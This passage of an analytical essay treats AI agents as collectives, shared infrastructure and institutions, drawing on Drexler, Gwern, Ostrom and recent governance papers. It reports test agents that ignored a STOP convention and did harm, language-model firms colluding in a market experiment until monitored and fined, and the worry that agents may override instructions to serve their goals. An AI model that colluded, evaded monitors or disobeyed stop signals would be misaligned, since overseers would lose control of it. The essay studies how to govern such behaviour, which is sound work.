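- It was *emergent*, because nobody deliberately created it.
- It was *persistent*, because conventions, projects and assignments outlasted individual agents.
- It was *differentiated*, because it was one entity with distinct roles inside it, such as owners, coordinators and recruiters.
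- It was *normatively effective*, because agents treated what it prescribed as a reason to act, although some disobeyed.

"Normatively effective" does not mean that the Board had any right to give orders, only that its prescriptions influenced what agents did.

Grinbaum argues that the Board was more than a statistical pattern but less than a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no unified way to make decisions and no mechanism for being held responsible. Without a decision procedure, it also wasn't a group agent on List and Pettit's account. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which constrain people without having goals of their own. These four features don't settle whether the Board would pass a formal test of agency.

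The records show agents handing over work and later agents continuing it, which is fairly strong evidence for persistence. The evidence for normative effectiveness is weaker because it relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which Grinbaum acknowledges is an imperfect guide. The logs were too long for people to read in full, so AI systems helped select the exchanges, and nobody knows how typical those exchanges are.

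Another complication is that STOP already has a meaning in English, whereas letters in the naming game mean nothing until agents agree on one. An agent could therefore obey STOP without having learned any convention from the others. Grinbaum partly concedes this when he says that the agents inherited their social vocabulary from training. Researchers could test this by replacing STOP with an arbitrary symbol and hiding its earlier uses from some of the agents. If only the agents that had seen those uses obeyed the symbol, the convention would explain their obedience.

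### What happened and what observers made of it

Nobody could follow 70,000 messages and files as a story, so journalists supplied one. Grinbaum compares the records with the press reports:

| In the records | In the retelling |
|---|---|
| Many agents | A "swarm" |
| Several temporary coordinators, who often delegated | Leaders |
| Agents that risked ending their own runs to inform others | Sacrifice "for the cause" |
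| Conventions that spread through use | A "hierarchical quasi-government" |

Grinbaum doesn't regard these retellings as simply false, because people can hardly make sense of thousands of small acts without turning them into events with a beginning and a main character. He calls one form of this a *Hermon moment*, after an ancient Jewish story in which 200 angels form a forbidden plan. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry it out together. Rousseau's social contract similarly presents the formation of a political community as a single act, though no such act need ever have taken place.

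The records contain no such oath among the OpenAI agents. The first message on the main board was a request for help. A less widely used board already existed, and the conventions that gave the main board its authority came later, so it would be an easy mistake to present that message as the moment when the agents united. It would be just as easy to mistake the best-known coordinator for their leader, though it was not even the main coordinator of the attack.

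Grinbaum's name for the entity, "The Board", carries some of the same risk because it suggests a body that meets and decides, which he says it was not. His claim that it was "one" entity is harder to support than his claim that conventions outlasted individual agents, because its membership changed and it had several coordinators. Like Timaite and Castelle, he warns that blaming a collective can draw scrutiny away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

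## AI as infrastructure: shared services without a single agent

The OpenAI test agents could organise themselves only because they had a message board. Studying that board as infrastructure means asking what depended on it and what would have stopped if it had failed. The same questions apply to the AI models that hospitals, firms and laboratories now share, whether or not those models are agents.

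### When something becomes infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996) developed an influential account of infrastructure in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* by studying a failed project, the Worm Community System. It was a digital library and publishing tool for about 1,400 biologists who worked on one species of tiny worm. Over three years, Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and spoke with more than 100 biologists. Most of them liked the system, but most had not signed on and many turned to the early web instead, so very little research ran on it.

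Star and Ruhleder hold that nothing is infrastructure by itself. A cook relies on the water supply without thinking about it, while for a plumber the same pipes are the job. They therefore ask *when* something is infrastructure, and they list eight marks. Shared AI models have most of them:

| Mark | Meaning | Shared AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded | It sits inside other technologies and arrangements | Yes. Much office software calls on a model that its users never chose |
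| Transparent in use | Nobody has to set it up again for each task | Partly. The model is always ready, but users must word requests and check answers |
| Wide reach | It extends beyond one place or event | Yes. One set of weights serves users in many countries |
| Learned through membership | Newcomers pick it up from colleagues, while outsiders have to study it | Increasingly. New programmers learn which jobs their team gives to a model |
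| Tied to habits of work | It shapes habits and they shape it, as with the typewriter keyboard | Yes. Job applicants reword their CVs to pass automated screening |
| Built on standards | Other tools can plug into it | Partly. Connecting is easy, but two models may answer the same request differently |
| Built on an installed base | It inherits the limits of what came before, as when optical fibres follow old railway lines | Yes. Models inherit the gaps in what people have written |
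| Visible when it breaks | A blackout makes everyone notice the grid | Only in an outage. A wrong answer can look just like a right one |

The comparison with a power grid is most misleading on the last mark. A failing model may keep producing fluent answers, whereas a grid that fails stops delivering electricity. The model is more like a slightly contaminated water main, which thousands of people may drink from before anyone tests the water.

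### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that even superhuman AI could take the form of shared services, a model he calls *Comprehensive AI Services*. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. If the services cover enough tasks, including building new services, together they can do anything that a single general intelligence could. AI development would speed up as services took over more of the research, without any one system rewriting itself. Later writers on "patchwork AGI" also locate general intelligence in a network.

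A translation service could have superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, and use it to choose the right words. Drexler sees no reason why this knowledge would lead the service to make plans for anything beyond the text.

Many people in AI safety had assumed that a set of highly rational AI systems would act as one agent. They relied partly on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency must choose as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Drexler gave three reasons why this doesn't turn a set of services into an agent:

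- The conditions are easy to meet. A program that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices, and its utility function may concern nothing except the task in front of it.
- The theorem is about one agent. There is no standard way to add up several agents' utilities, and rational agents can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. The two programs that got stuck on 0, when both would have gained from choosing 1, are an example.
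- A client can put the same question to rival services, or pay one to find faults in another's proposal. Anyone who models them all as a single agent has assumed those options away.

These are good arguments that services need not form an agent, but they don't show that services won't. Drexler accepted that people could combine services into an agent and that one could emerge unintentionally.

His own worked example is engineering design. Suppose a town wants a footbridge:

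1. One service talks to the council. It asks who will use the bridge and what the town can spend, and turns the answers and sketches into a rough description.
2. Another service turns the description into a specification, with a span of 40 metres, a maximum load and a minimum height above the water.
3. A third proposes designs. Others simulate each design in wind and flood and score it against the specification, as well as against requirements that nobody thought to mention, such as keeping the riverside path open. The cycle repeats many times.
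4. A shared library stores the results so that later projects can reuse them.
5. Rival services look for flaws in the best designs, and the council chooses one.
6. Once the bridge is open, inspection reports go back to the developers, who use them to improve the design services.

The council wants a bridge, but none of the services needs to have that goal. Developers select the design service for good designs at low cost, so any effort it spent on influencing the council would make it less likely to be selected. Drexler compares this to a racing car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its builders left out everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, Hutchins's navigation team worked out where the ship was while someone else decided where it should go.

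### Why the services might not stay separate

If the town lets one more service choose the design, order the steel and revise the budget, it has something much more like an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition will push people to take this step. One reason is speed. If human review takes up a share *h* of the time a job needs, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. If a ten-hour job includes one hour of review and AI cuts the other nine hours to six minutes, review takes up 91% of the remaining time, and the temptation to drop it is far greater. Gwern's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a program that can choose which data to collect and how long to think about them will learn more than one that can't.

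*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a critique based partly on conversations with Drexler, argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. Writing an essay, for example, requires keeping the whole argument in mind, and it is unclear which service would do that. Something must also decide how to combine services for a new task. An overseer that did this well would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, and if it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Shareholders might create such a system on purpose. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's strategy or execution, they may remove the executive and tell the system to maximise the value of their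 shares.

In reply, Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile defence or high-speed trading, a delay can mean defeat, so people will hand over control to AI. Strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and a system that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options for people to choose from. He adds that powerful people seldom give up their authority voluntarily. But he concedes that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

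The reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can keep their authority but stop using it. A council that receives ten proposals a day and always approves the one at the top of the list still formally makes the decisions. Gwern points to drivers who follow satellite navigation and lose the skill they would need to correct it.

Now that AI agents are common, each side can claim to have been partly right. People wanted systems that act, as Gwern predicted, but the agents mostly work as parts of larger arrangements. In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that the first truly powerful AI people met would be a collection of interacting services. Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (published by January 2026) that "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. The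 enzyme search fits this description fairly well, since it was a bounded task whose results went to biologists.

The components have changed most since 2019. Drexler expected developers to build specialised services and trim away every skill a service didn't need. In the enzyme search, one general model served as both supervisor and reader, so instructions, permissions and time limits kept each agent to its job. Such limits can fail, as they did with the OpenAI test agents. Those agents did harm, but if Grinbaum is right that they never became a corporate agent, Drexler was correct that many AI systems need not merge into one.

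Drexler now proposes to counter collusion by giving AI systems opposing roles and diverse training, and by restricting how they communicate. A message board open to all of them removes the restriction on communication, and using one model for every role removes much of the diversity. His argument therefore supports building AI systems the way he proposes more than it supports confidence in existing ones.

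### A price that can place orders

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues go further than Drexler and deny that large models are agents. They group these models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all take more information than any person could absorb and condense it into a form people can use to coordinate.

The main example is the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices, which he illustrated with tin. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price goes up. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin, though most never learn which of these happened. The price compresses a huge number of facts about mines, factories and customers into one number. The compression is *lossy*, meaning nobody can recover those facts from the price, because very different events can produce the same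 one.

A large model does something similar with text, pictures and video. Someone who asks it for help with a job application draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants, and on the judgments of people who rated the model's answers during training. The model keeps many of the patterns in the applicants' writing but loses much of the detail. Unlike a price, it can also rearrange what it has kept, for example by turning a plain argument into a flowery one.

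This comparison helps show what a summary leaves out. Prices don't reflect the damage from carbon emissions unless a government taxes the emissions. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Models tend to be least accurate about situations rare in their training data, so people in unusual circumstances are likely to get worse answers. Farrell and colleagues also point out that societies needed further institutions to deal with the faults of earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, and that creating them took long, deliberate effort.

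But a manufacturer still has to read the price of tin, decide how much to order and pay the bill. An AI system that can place the order does part of the manufacturer's job as well as the market's, so it matters what the system is trying to achieve, how much it may spend and who can stop it. Farrell and colleagues accepted that future AI systems might be more like agents, but thought those of early 2025 were very far from it. The instance that noticed, counted and reported the DNA repeats is hard to describe as only a summary of what other people have written.

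One could answer that the model is still a summary, and that the software around it makes it an agent. That division seems fair, and it preserves the warning about lost information. But it also means that a company can't use a theory of the model alone to predict what will happen when it gives the whole system a budget.

### Infrastructure for agents to use

Programs that act also need infrastructure of their own. Alan Chan and colleagues described it in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They mean technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that influence how agents deal with the world. Such systems would have three functions, which the order for tin can illustrate:

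- *Attributing actions.* The supplier needs to know which agent placed the order and which company stands behind it. An identifier could link the agent to the company's verified identity, and a certificate could state what the agent is able or allowed to do.
- *Shaping interactions.* Agents could send their orders through a separate channel, which the supplier could close without shutting out human customers. An oversight layer could hold any order above a certain sum until a manager approved it.
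- *Detecting and repairing harm.* The supplier could report a suspicious order to a body that looks for similar cases, and the company could have a fixed period in which to reverse it.

Drexler would limit what each component does, while Chan and colleagues put controls around the agents. Those controls could still work when one general model fills every role. The OpenAI test agents' markers were a crude version of such controls, but "owner" referred to another agent rather than a responsible person, and nothing forced an agent to obey STOP.

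Proper infrastructure has limits too. A company can reverse an order but can't undo the leak of a secret to a competitor. Identifiers achieve little if suppliers accept orders from agents without them. If every agent must consult one registry before it acts, a fault in the registry stops them all.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Shared infrastructure exposes all its users to the same fault. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and that on any day each hospital's system has a 1% chance of a serious error. On average, 10 hospitals a day will be affected, whether they use 1,000 independent systems or all share one. With independent systems, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 3, while with one shared system it is zero on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other. A team of experts who could help 50 hospitals a day would practically always cope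 with the independent systems, but would leave 950 hospitals without help when the shared system failed.

Shared errors also remove second chances. If five employers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, the chance that all five do so is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use one model that gives the same verdict every time, that chance is 1 in 5.

But sharing has advantages. The hospitals could pay for much better testing of a single system, and one repair would fix it everywhere. If this halved the error rate, the system would fail at an average of five hospitals a day instead of ten. Whether that is worth an occasional day when it fails at all 1,000 depends on how well the hospitals can manage without it.

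Institutions have already made mistakes of this kind with simpler software. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that estimated how ill patients were from how much hospitals had spent on them. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A patient who went to another hospital with the same software would presumably have met the same error. The paper also describes a British government system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims as possible fraud, and a formula that in 2020 marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools all at once. The British cases show how far one error can spread, but each system had a single user, the government, so the healthcare case is closer to the danger of many users relying on one model.

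For language models, the evidence comes mostly from tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In the 2026 panel, the votes of nine judges were likewise worth only two independent ones. A hospital that buys a backup from another supplier may therefore get less protection than it expects. A simple list of dangerous drug combinations might be a better backup, because its faults would probably be different.

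Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Gwern cites navigation apps, which find a good route for each driver and so change the traffic for everyone, sometimes for the worse. The app may have been right about every road when it gave its advice. More accurate models wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since drivers who trust an app more may follow it more closely.

### Whether AI is a fourth actor

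Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues consider the comparison with infrastructure part of an "analogy trap". Regulators treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure because they already have rules for those things. When they compare it to a nuclear plant or an aircraft, for example, they test and certify it in advance, which works only if they can already specify the risks. The analogies also imply that AI merely passes on the power of whoever uses it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems now hold power themselves, and propose treating these systems as a fourth societal actor alongside people, the state and enterprises.

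They call something an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat what it produces as decisions and cannot easily bypass or overrule it. They don't claim that such a system is conscious or should be a legal person. A market doesn't qualify, because it has no clear boundary and no single source of decisions. They add that AI has only borrowed authority. An algorithm that makes a mistake can't explain itself, apologise and reform as a government can, so its failure damages the institution that relied on it.

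The proposed remedy is a system of checks and balances modelled on the American constitution. Local communities could refuse an AI system after assessing its effects, and permission for AI to make decisions would expire unless renewed. At the centre, oversight bodies could demand evidence, those who deploy AI would have to act in the interest of the people it affects, and AI would be banned from making decisions in areas such as criminal sentencing.

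The definition of an actor seems too broad. A railway timetable meets it, since commuters arrange their mornings around the timetable, treat its times as decisions and can't overrule it, but the power belongs to the railway company. Some of the paper's examples fit the definition poorly because the owners did overrule their systems. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and the British government withdrew its grading formula after a public outcry. The benefits system is a better example, since the government paused only parts of it and kept the underlying logic.

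The remedy also does not depend on there being a fourth actor. Nearly all the proposed rules bind the companies and public bodies that build or use AI, and a legislature could adopt them while treating AI as infrastructure. It could still take power into account. Star and Ruhleder had already warned that loose talk of infrastructure can hide how one powerful group's agenda becomes the standard for everyone else. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves list being embedded in infrastructure as one of the four qualities that make an AI system an actor.

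Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' proposal is most attractive where no existing actor chose the result. If 1,000 hospitals separately pick the same model, none of them has decided that they should all fail on the same day. But the model can't pay compensation or promise to do better, and the proposal leaves accountability to future work. This definition also excludes the order formed by the OpenAI test agents if it was like a market, as Grinbaum suggests, even though those agents might look like a stronger case for a fourth actor.

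## AI as an institution: roles, rules and enforcement

Suppose the 1,000 hospitals that share a prescription checker agree that a second reviewer must approve every high dose, that an outside office will record errors, and that a checker with too many errors is suspended until someone retests it. The hospitals still use the AI as infrastructure, but they have also built an institution around it, with roles, rules for those roles, and consequences for breaking the rules.

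### Rules, sanctions and offices

The economist Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game in a society, and organisations as the players. Some rules are written, like contract law, and some are customs, like returning a favour. Both kinds let people deal with strangers without having to work out what each one might do. Boer and Sileno add an argument from another economist, Ronald Heiner, that when a problem is much too hard for an agent, the agent usually does better over time by following simple rules than by looking for the best choice.

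The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied which rules last when people share resources such as fishing grounds, where it is hard to keep others out and every catch leaves less for everyone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that she found irrigation districts, inshore fisheries and alpine pastures that communities had run themselves, in many cases for centuries. Many theorists had expected users to ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took over.

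Ostrom looked at *rules in use*, the rules people actually follow and enforce, which may differ from the written ones. In the arrangements that lasted, users generally helped to make the rules, and the monitors were accountable to the users, as *From Firms to Computation* (2025) notes in its list of her principles. Sanctions were also *graduated*, so a fisher might pay a token fine for a first offence and lose access only after several. In laboratory versions of the problem, which Ruan and Zhang summarise in *AgentCity* (2026), groups achieved 37% of the possible gains when they couldn't communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose sanctions on themselves.

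The philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate an existing activity from rules that create something new. Driving would exist without speed limits, but there would be no checkmate without the rules of chess. Searle gave rules of the second kind the form "X counts as Y in context C". In a court, for example, a certain person counts as a judge, and certain words from her count as a prison sentence. A passer-by could say the same words in the same room without any effect. The judge has this power only as long as people accept the rule.

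An AI that reviews program changes needs a role, rules and enforcement. Its "yes" has to count as approval, programmers have to know what it will ask for, and someone has to check its work and be able to act when it is bad.

### Why a role suits an agent that may not last

When a judge retires, her powers and unfinished cases pass to a successor, because they belong to the office. The same arrangement suits AI agents, because an instance often stops running when its task ends. A company can attach permissions, a case file and a deadline to the post of security reviewer, and any instance that can read the file can take over, even if it runs on a different model.

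Copying an AI agent can leave two holders of the same post, which rarely happens in human offices. If an operator starts two instances of an AI reviewer from the same saved point, both will act as the reviewer. If the reviewer can approve payments, the company may pay twice. The company therefore has to tie the post to something that only one instance can hold at a time, such as a digital key that stops working when the post passes to another instance.

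Deletion makes it difficult to punish AI agents. If an instance breaks a rule and then ends, penalizing the instance achieves nothing, and penalizing the role it held punishes a successor that did nothing wrong. Anyone governing agents by sanctions has to decide where to keep the record of an offence and who bears the penalty.

### The Institutional AI proposal

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and written instructions can't guarantee good behaviour from capable agents, which may override both when that serves their goals. They propose putting constraints outside the agents, so that the constraints work the same way whatever the agents' goals are.

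They start from a grammar of rules by Sue Crawford and Ostrom. A norm states who must, may or must not do something, and when. A rule also has an "or else". "Firms must choose their output independently" is a norm, and it becomes a rule if we add "or else they receive a warning". Pierucci and colleagues think that prompts and training supply only norms, so their institution supplies the "or else":

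1. The designers publish a *manifest*, a file that states the rules in a form that both people and programs can read.
2. The manifest contains a *governance graph*. Its points are the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Its arrows are the permitted moves between them, each with a trigger and a duration. Some arrows lead back to active.
3. A monitoring program called the *Oracle* compares the public record of what agents do with the rules, and opens a case when it finds evidence of a breach.
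4. Another program, the *Controller*, checks that the graph allows the move, applies the penalty and adds an entry to a log that nobody can rewrite.

The aim is to make compliance each agent's best response, the choice that serves its own goals best. Suppose that breaking a rule gains an agent Δ, and that the institution detects the breach with probability *p* and imposes a penalty worth *S*. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

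*pS* ≥ Δ.

If the gain from a breach is $1,000 and the institution detects one in four, the penalty must be worth at least $4,000. If it detects every breach, $1,000 is enough. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) uses nearly the same inequality to explain how communities that watch each other closely can manage with light sanctions.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that this approach also scales better than inspecting agents. They argue that 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs that might go wrong together, whereas designers need to verify the graph only once. This seems too optimistic, because a more capable agent or a larger coalition may find a more profitable breach. The designers would then have to verify the graph again to check that the penalties still exceed the gains.

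### Testing it on two firms

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, tests the idea. Two firms, each run by a language model, decide every round how much of each of two products to make. The more they make of a product in total, the lower its price. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see past outputs, prices and profits. They can both profit if each leaves one product to the other.

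The experiment builds on one by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can each make two products. The price of a product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is its total output, and a unit costs a firm 40 for the product it is better at and 50 for the other. If both firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its better product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of one product and earns $1,800. Collusion therefore earns each firm about $356 more a round. The institution's lowest fine is 35% of a round's profit, or $630 here, so it would deter a firm that expected to pay it at least 56% of the time.

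The Oracle applies fixed thresholds to four signs of collusion:

- both firms change their output sharply in the same direction;
- their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominates a product;
- a firm concentrates on one product.

The penalties begin with a warning. Fines follow, rising from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is a suspension of several rounds. A firm can reduce its fines by returning to a more competitive pattern. Each round, both firms receive a notice about their standing and how to recover it.

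Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this institution with two alternatives, one with no rules and one with a ban on collusion in the prompt. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against themselves and one another.

| | No rules | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
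| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the score in all six pairings. The ban had mixed effects. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban (2.40, against 3.20 without it), but pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more (3.60 against 2.93).

This is good evidence that enforcement can change behaviour where a ban doesn't, but weaker evidence that the agents saw compliance as their best response. The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. If the agents had understood from the start that collusion would be unprofitable, the institution would have needed few penalties. More likely, they learned from being caught. The notices may also have helped because they specified what firms had to change. Repeating the experiment with notices but no fines would show how much.

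The collusion score is based on market dominance and specialisation, two of the signs that trigger penalties. Firms could therefore lower their score by avoiding those patterns and still keep prices high, for example by each making less of both products. The 16% fall in profits suggests they didn't manage this completely, but fines may account for part of the fall. The prices customers paid would be a better measure.

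### Dividing powers among agents

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which the same agents plan the work, do it and judge the results. Ruan proposes a remedy modelled on a constitution, in which one branch sets the terms of a job, another does the job, and a third checks the results before anyone can use them.

Ruan and Zhang adapt this for agents with many different owners, who can't simply order one another's agents about. In their version agents write the working rules, software carries them out and humans judge disputes:

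1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal for dividing up a piece of work.
2. The agents discuss it and then rank the options. At least 60% must take part, and the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons is adopted.
3. A program checks the result against a constitution that humans wrote and agents can't change.
4. The rules become a *smart contract*, a program on a public blockchain that carries out its own terms.
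5. Agents bid for the tasks. Reputation and skill make up 60% of a bid's score and price makes up 40%.
6. A panel of humans can freeze an agent or penalise its owner, who has put down a deposit.

AgentCity is appealing because people can read the contracts even if they can't follow the agents' reasoning. But it is still only a design. When Ruan and Zhang described it in April 2026, they had run a pilot with five agents, and the main experiment, with 200 agents, was in progress. They predict that agents will complete over 80% of a project's milestones with the full system and less than 40% without it. They also calculate that under the default settings the system's treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so humans would have to adjust the fees or rewards. Ruan's earlier paper illustrates its design only by walking through the steps of a cross-border payment.

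*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) placed agents in government roles under three systems of authority and oversight. Its results provide a little evidence that failures may depend less on which model fills a role than on the institution around it.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) points out that adding agents does not by itself divide power. If a planner and a reviewer can each approve a payment, the reviewer is one more way to get it approved. If both must approve it, a bad payment goes through only if both go wrong, but this may still offer little protection when they run on the same model and share its errors. James Madison, who helped design the American separation of powers, expected rival office-holders' ambitions to check one another, but copies of a model have no rival ambitions unless someone gives them different goals.

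*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler approach, with a working proof of concept. Agents may plan however they like, but before an irreversible step, such as transferring money, they must provide the evidence the institution requires. A bank could use this approach without dividing its agents into branches. The approach would be less useful for the two firms, because no single decision about output is irreversible or even clearly wrong.

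### When better rules beat better models

Han compared two ways to improve a group of agents that performs poorly, which were using a better model and changing the rules by which the agents share information. In these experiments, an institution consists of rules about who reports what, which reports count, how the group updates its shared record, and how the record reaches the agent that decides. This definition is less demanding than Ostrom's, because a table of facts that a program checks qualifies even if nobody holds an office or faces a penalty.

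Han looked at four places where a group's handling of information can fail:

| Where it fails | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access: facts don't reach whoever decides | Collect every clue in a shared table | A small model with the rule beat a large one without it by 58 points |
| Admission: false or repeated reports count as evidence | Check each report against its source | With faulty reports, accuracy was 100% instead of 0% |
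| Maintenance: the record goes out of date, or agents misreport | Replace old entries; audit some reports | Updating gave uncertain gains; audits doubled accuracy in a simulation |
| Action: the decider can't use the record | Present the evidence as a network of linked facts | Plain passages in order worked better by 7 points |

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B as the small model and Llama 3.3 70B as the large one, with 50 runs each. Han also broke the rules on purpose, for example by making a credential meaningless, to check that the gains came from the rules and not the extra work.

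In the test of access, accuracy depended on how many of the 16 clues the agents read between them. It was 26% when three agents read two clues each, 96% when they read four each, and 100% when four agents covered all 16. As with hidden profiles, the 58-point gap comes mostly from who had the facts, so it doesn't show that the small model reasons better.

Deciding which reports to admit required more than checking their format. When Han inserted a well-formed but false entry, checking entries against the original clues gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking their format. In another test, where several reports repeated the same mistake, the small model with source checks beat the large model by 68 points.

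The results on maintenance were less clear. A rule for replacing outdated entries helped two models by 15 points and Qwen 235B by 30, but only the last gain was clearly different from zero. Han also simulated agents that could profit from false reports. Auditing 10% of the reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was better than giving the agents more reliable information without audits. When audits couldn't distinguish true reports from false ones, none of the four penalty levels had any effect, as *pS* ≥ Δ predicts when *p* is zero. But when Han had real language models make the reports, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions, so the finding applies only to the simulated agents.

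Some questions can only be answered by using several passages. For these, following links between the people and places mentioned found 13.5 points more of the necessary passages than a keyword search did, but the effect on the final answers was too uncertain to call an improvement. A trained ranking model, with no hand-written rule about links, found 7 points more than link-following did.

Stronger models can also make a rule unnecessary. In three further tests with ten runs each, DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot from the rules and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, because it could infer the information the rules would have provided from the raw records.

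Han concludes that better rules help more than a better model when the failure would persist with a more capable model, the rule relies on something that can be checked, and whoever makes the decision can use the result. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test whether its old rules are still worth the burden they impose. It should be slower to drop a rule that supplies missing facts, because an upgrade won't supply them.

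### Why have a team at all?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract, and a firm avoids some of this by hiring someone and telling them what to do. Management is costly too, so a firm should grow only until doing one more thing itself costs as much as buying it.

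In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) uses *contextual transaction cost* to mean the cost of making one agent's context usable by another. Suppose an agent summarises a 200-page contract and asks a second agent to assess one clause. The summary may leave out a definition on page 12. The second agent has to read the summary and perhaps check it against the contract, and if the advice is wrong, someone has to find out where the error began. Splitting work across a team of AI agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed these costs and the extra computing.

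Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven arrangements. Compared with a single agent, a team with a shared record scored 7.6 points higher on efficiency, and one that changed its organisation to suit the task scored 11.4 points higher. A hierarchy with a manager scored 7.9 points lower and a committee 12.7 points lower. But the simulation assumes that some arrangements have particular drawbacks, so its results mostly follow from Liu's theory.

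The runs with real models were less favourable to teams:

| Commercial models, 12 runs per arrangement | Quality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| Sequence of specialists | 89.0 | 39.9 |
| Shared record | 94.1 | 45.1 |
| Adaptive team | 92.6 | 53.6 |

A single agent was by far the most efficient, partly because the tasks were within its abilities. With weaker open models, a sequence of specialists raised quality from 68.6 to 76.2, though efficiency still fell. The samples are small, and the efficiency measure penalizes teams for coordination by definition. A law firm that badly needs the extra two points of quality might reasonably choose the shared record despite its lower efficiency.

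The comparison with Coase shows why organising AI agents like a company's staff may not help. A human manager saves people with different interests from bargaining over every task, but copies of one model working for one company have little to bargain about. A manager agent may therefore add only another summary that loses detail. Bargaining and enforcement do matter when agents belong to different companies.

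### What agents lack

Human institutions depend on more than rules. People usually care about their reputation and have something to lose, and an organisation seldom replaces everyone at once.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how, long before modern regulators existed, merchants kept records of past behaviour and formed clubs that could shut out cheats. These methods depended on knowing each merchant's identity, and AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems for that. An instance may not last long enough to earn a reputation, and an operator can rename an agent that has a bad one.

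In AgentCity, each agent has a reputation score that moves part of the way towards its latest result. New agents start at 0.5, so an agent whose score has fallen to 0.3 would benefit from returning as a new one. Ruan and Zhang try to prevent this by requiring a deposit and permanently linking every agent to its owner, which makes the owner's reputation matter more than the agent's.

It's also unclear what an agent can lose. Pierucci and colleagues accept that agents may lack the moral commitments and emotions that help people follow rules, so they rely on formal penalties alone. But a fine deters only an agent that treats it as a loss. The agents in the market experiment were instructed to maximise profit, so fines worked against their goal. An agent with a different goal might ignore them. AgentCity takes the money from the human owner, who can lose it. The owner then has to notice the penalty,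 work out what caused it and change the agent, which may make thousands of decisions in the meantime. An owner who doesn't mind paying can let the agent continue until the human panel freezes it.

The remaining difference is turnover. In a navy navigation team, newcomers learn from those who stay, but a company can replace all its AI instances overnight, and any unwritten custom may disappear with them. Proponents suggest writing everything down in the manifest and the log, which lets a new instance read all the rules before it starts. However, a threshold set for the old model may not suit the new one.

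*Governance by Design* (2026) argues that Ostrom's principles don't address how a community maintains its values, because people in the villages and fisheries she studied could take shared values for granted. Agents from different companies can't assume they share values, so the paper proposes keeping her principles and adding institutions that produce and monitor common values.

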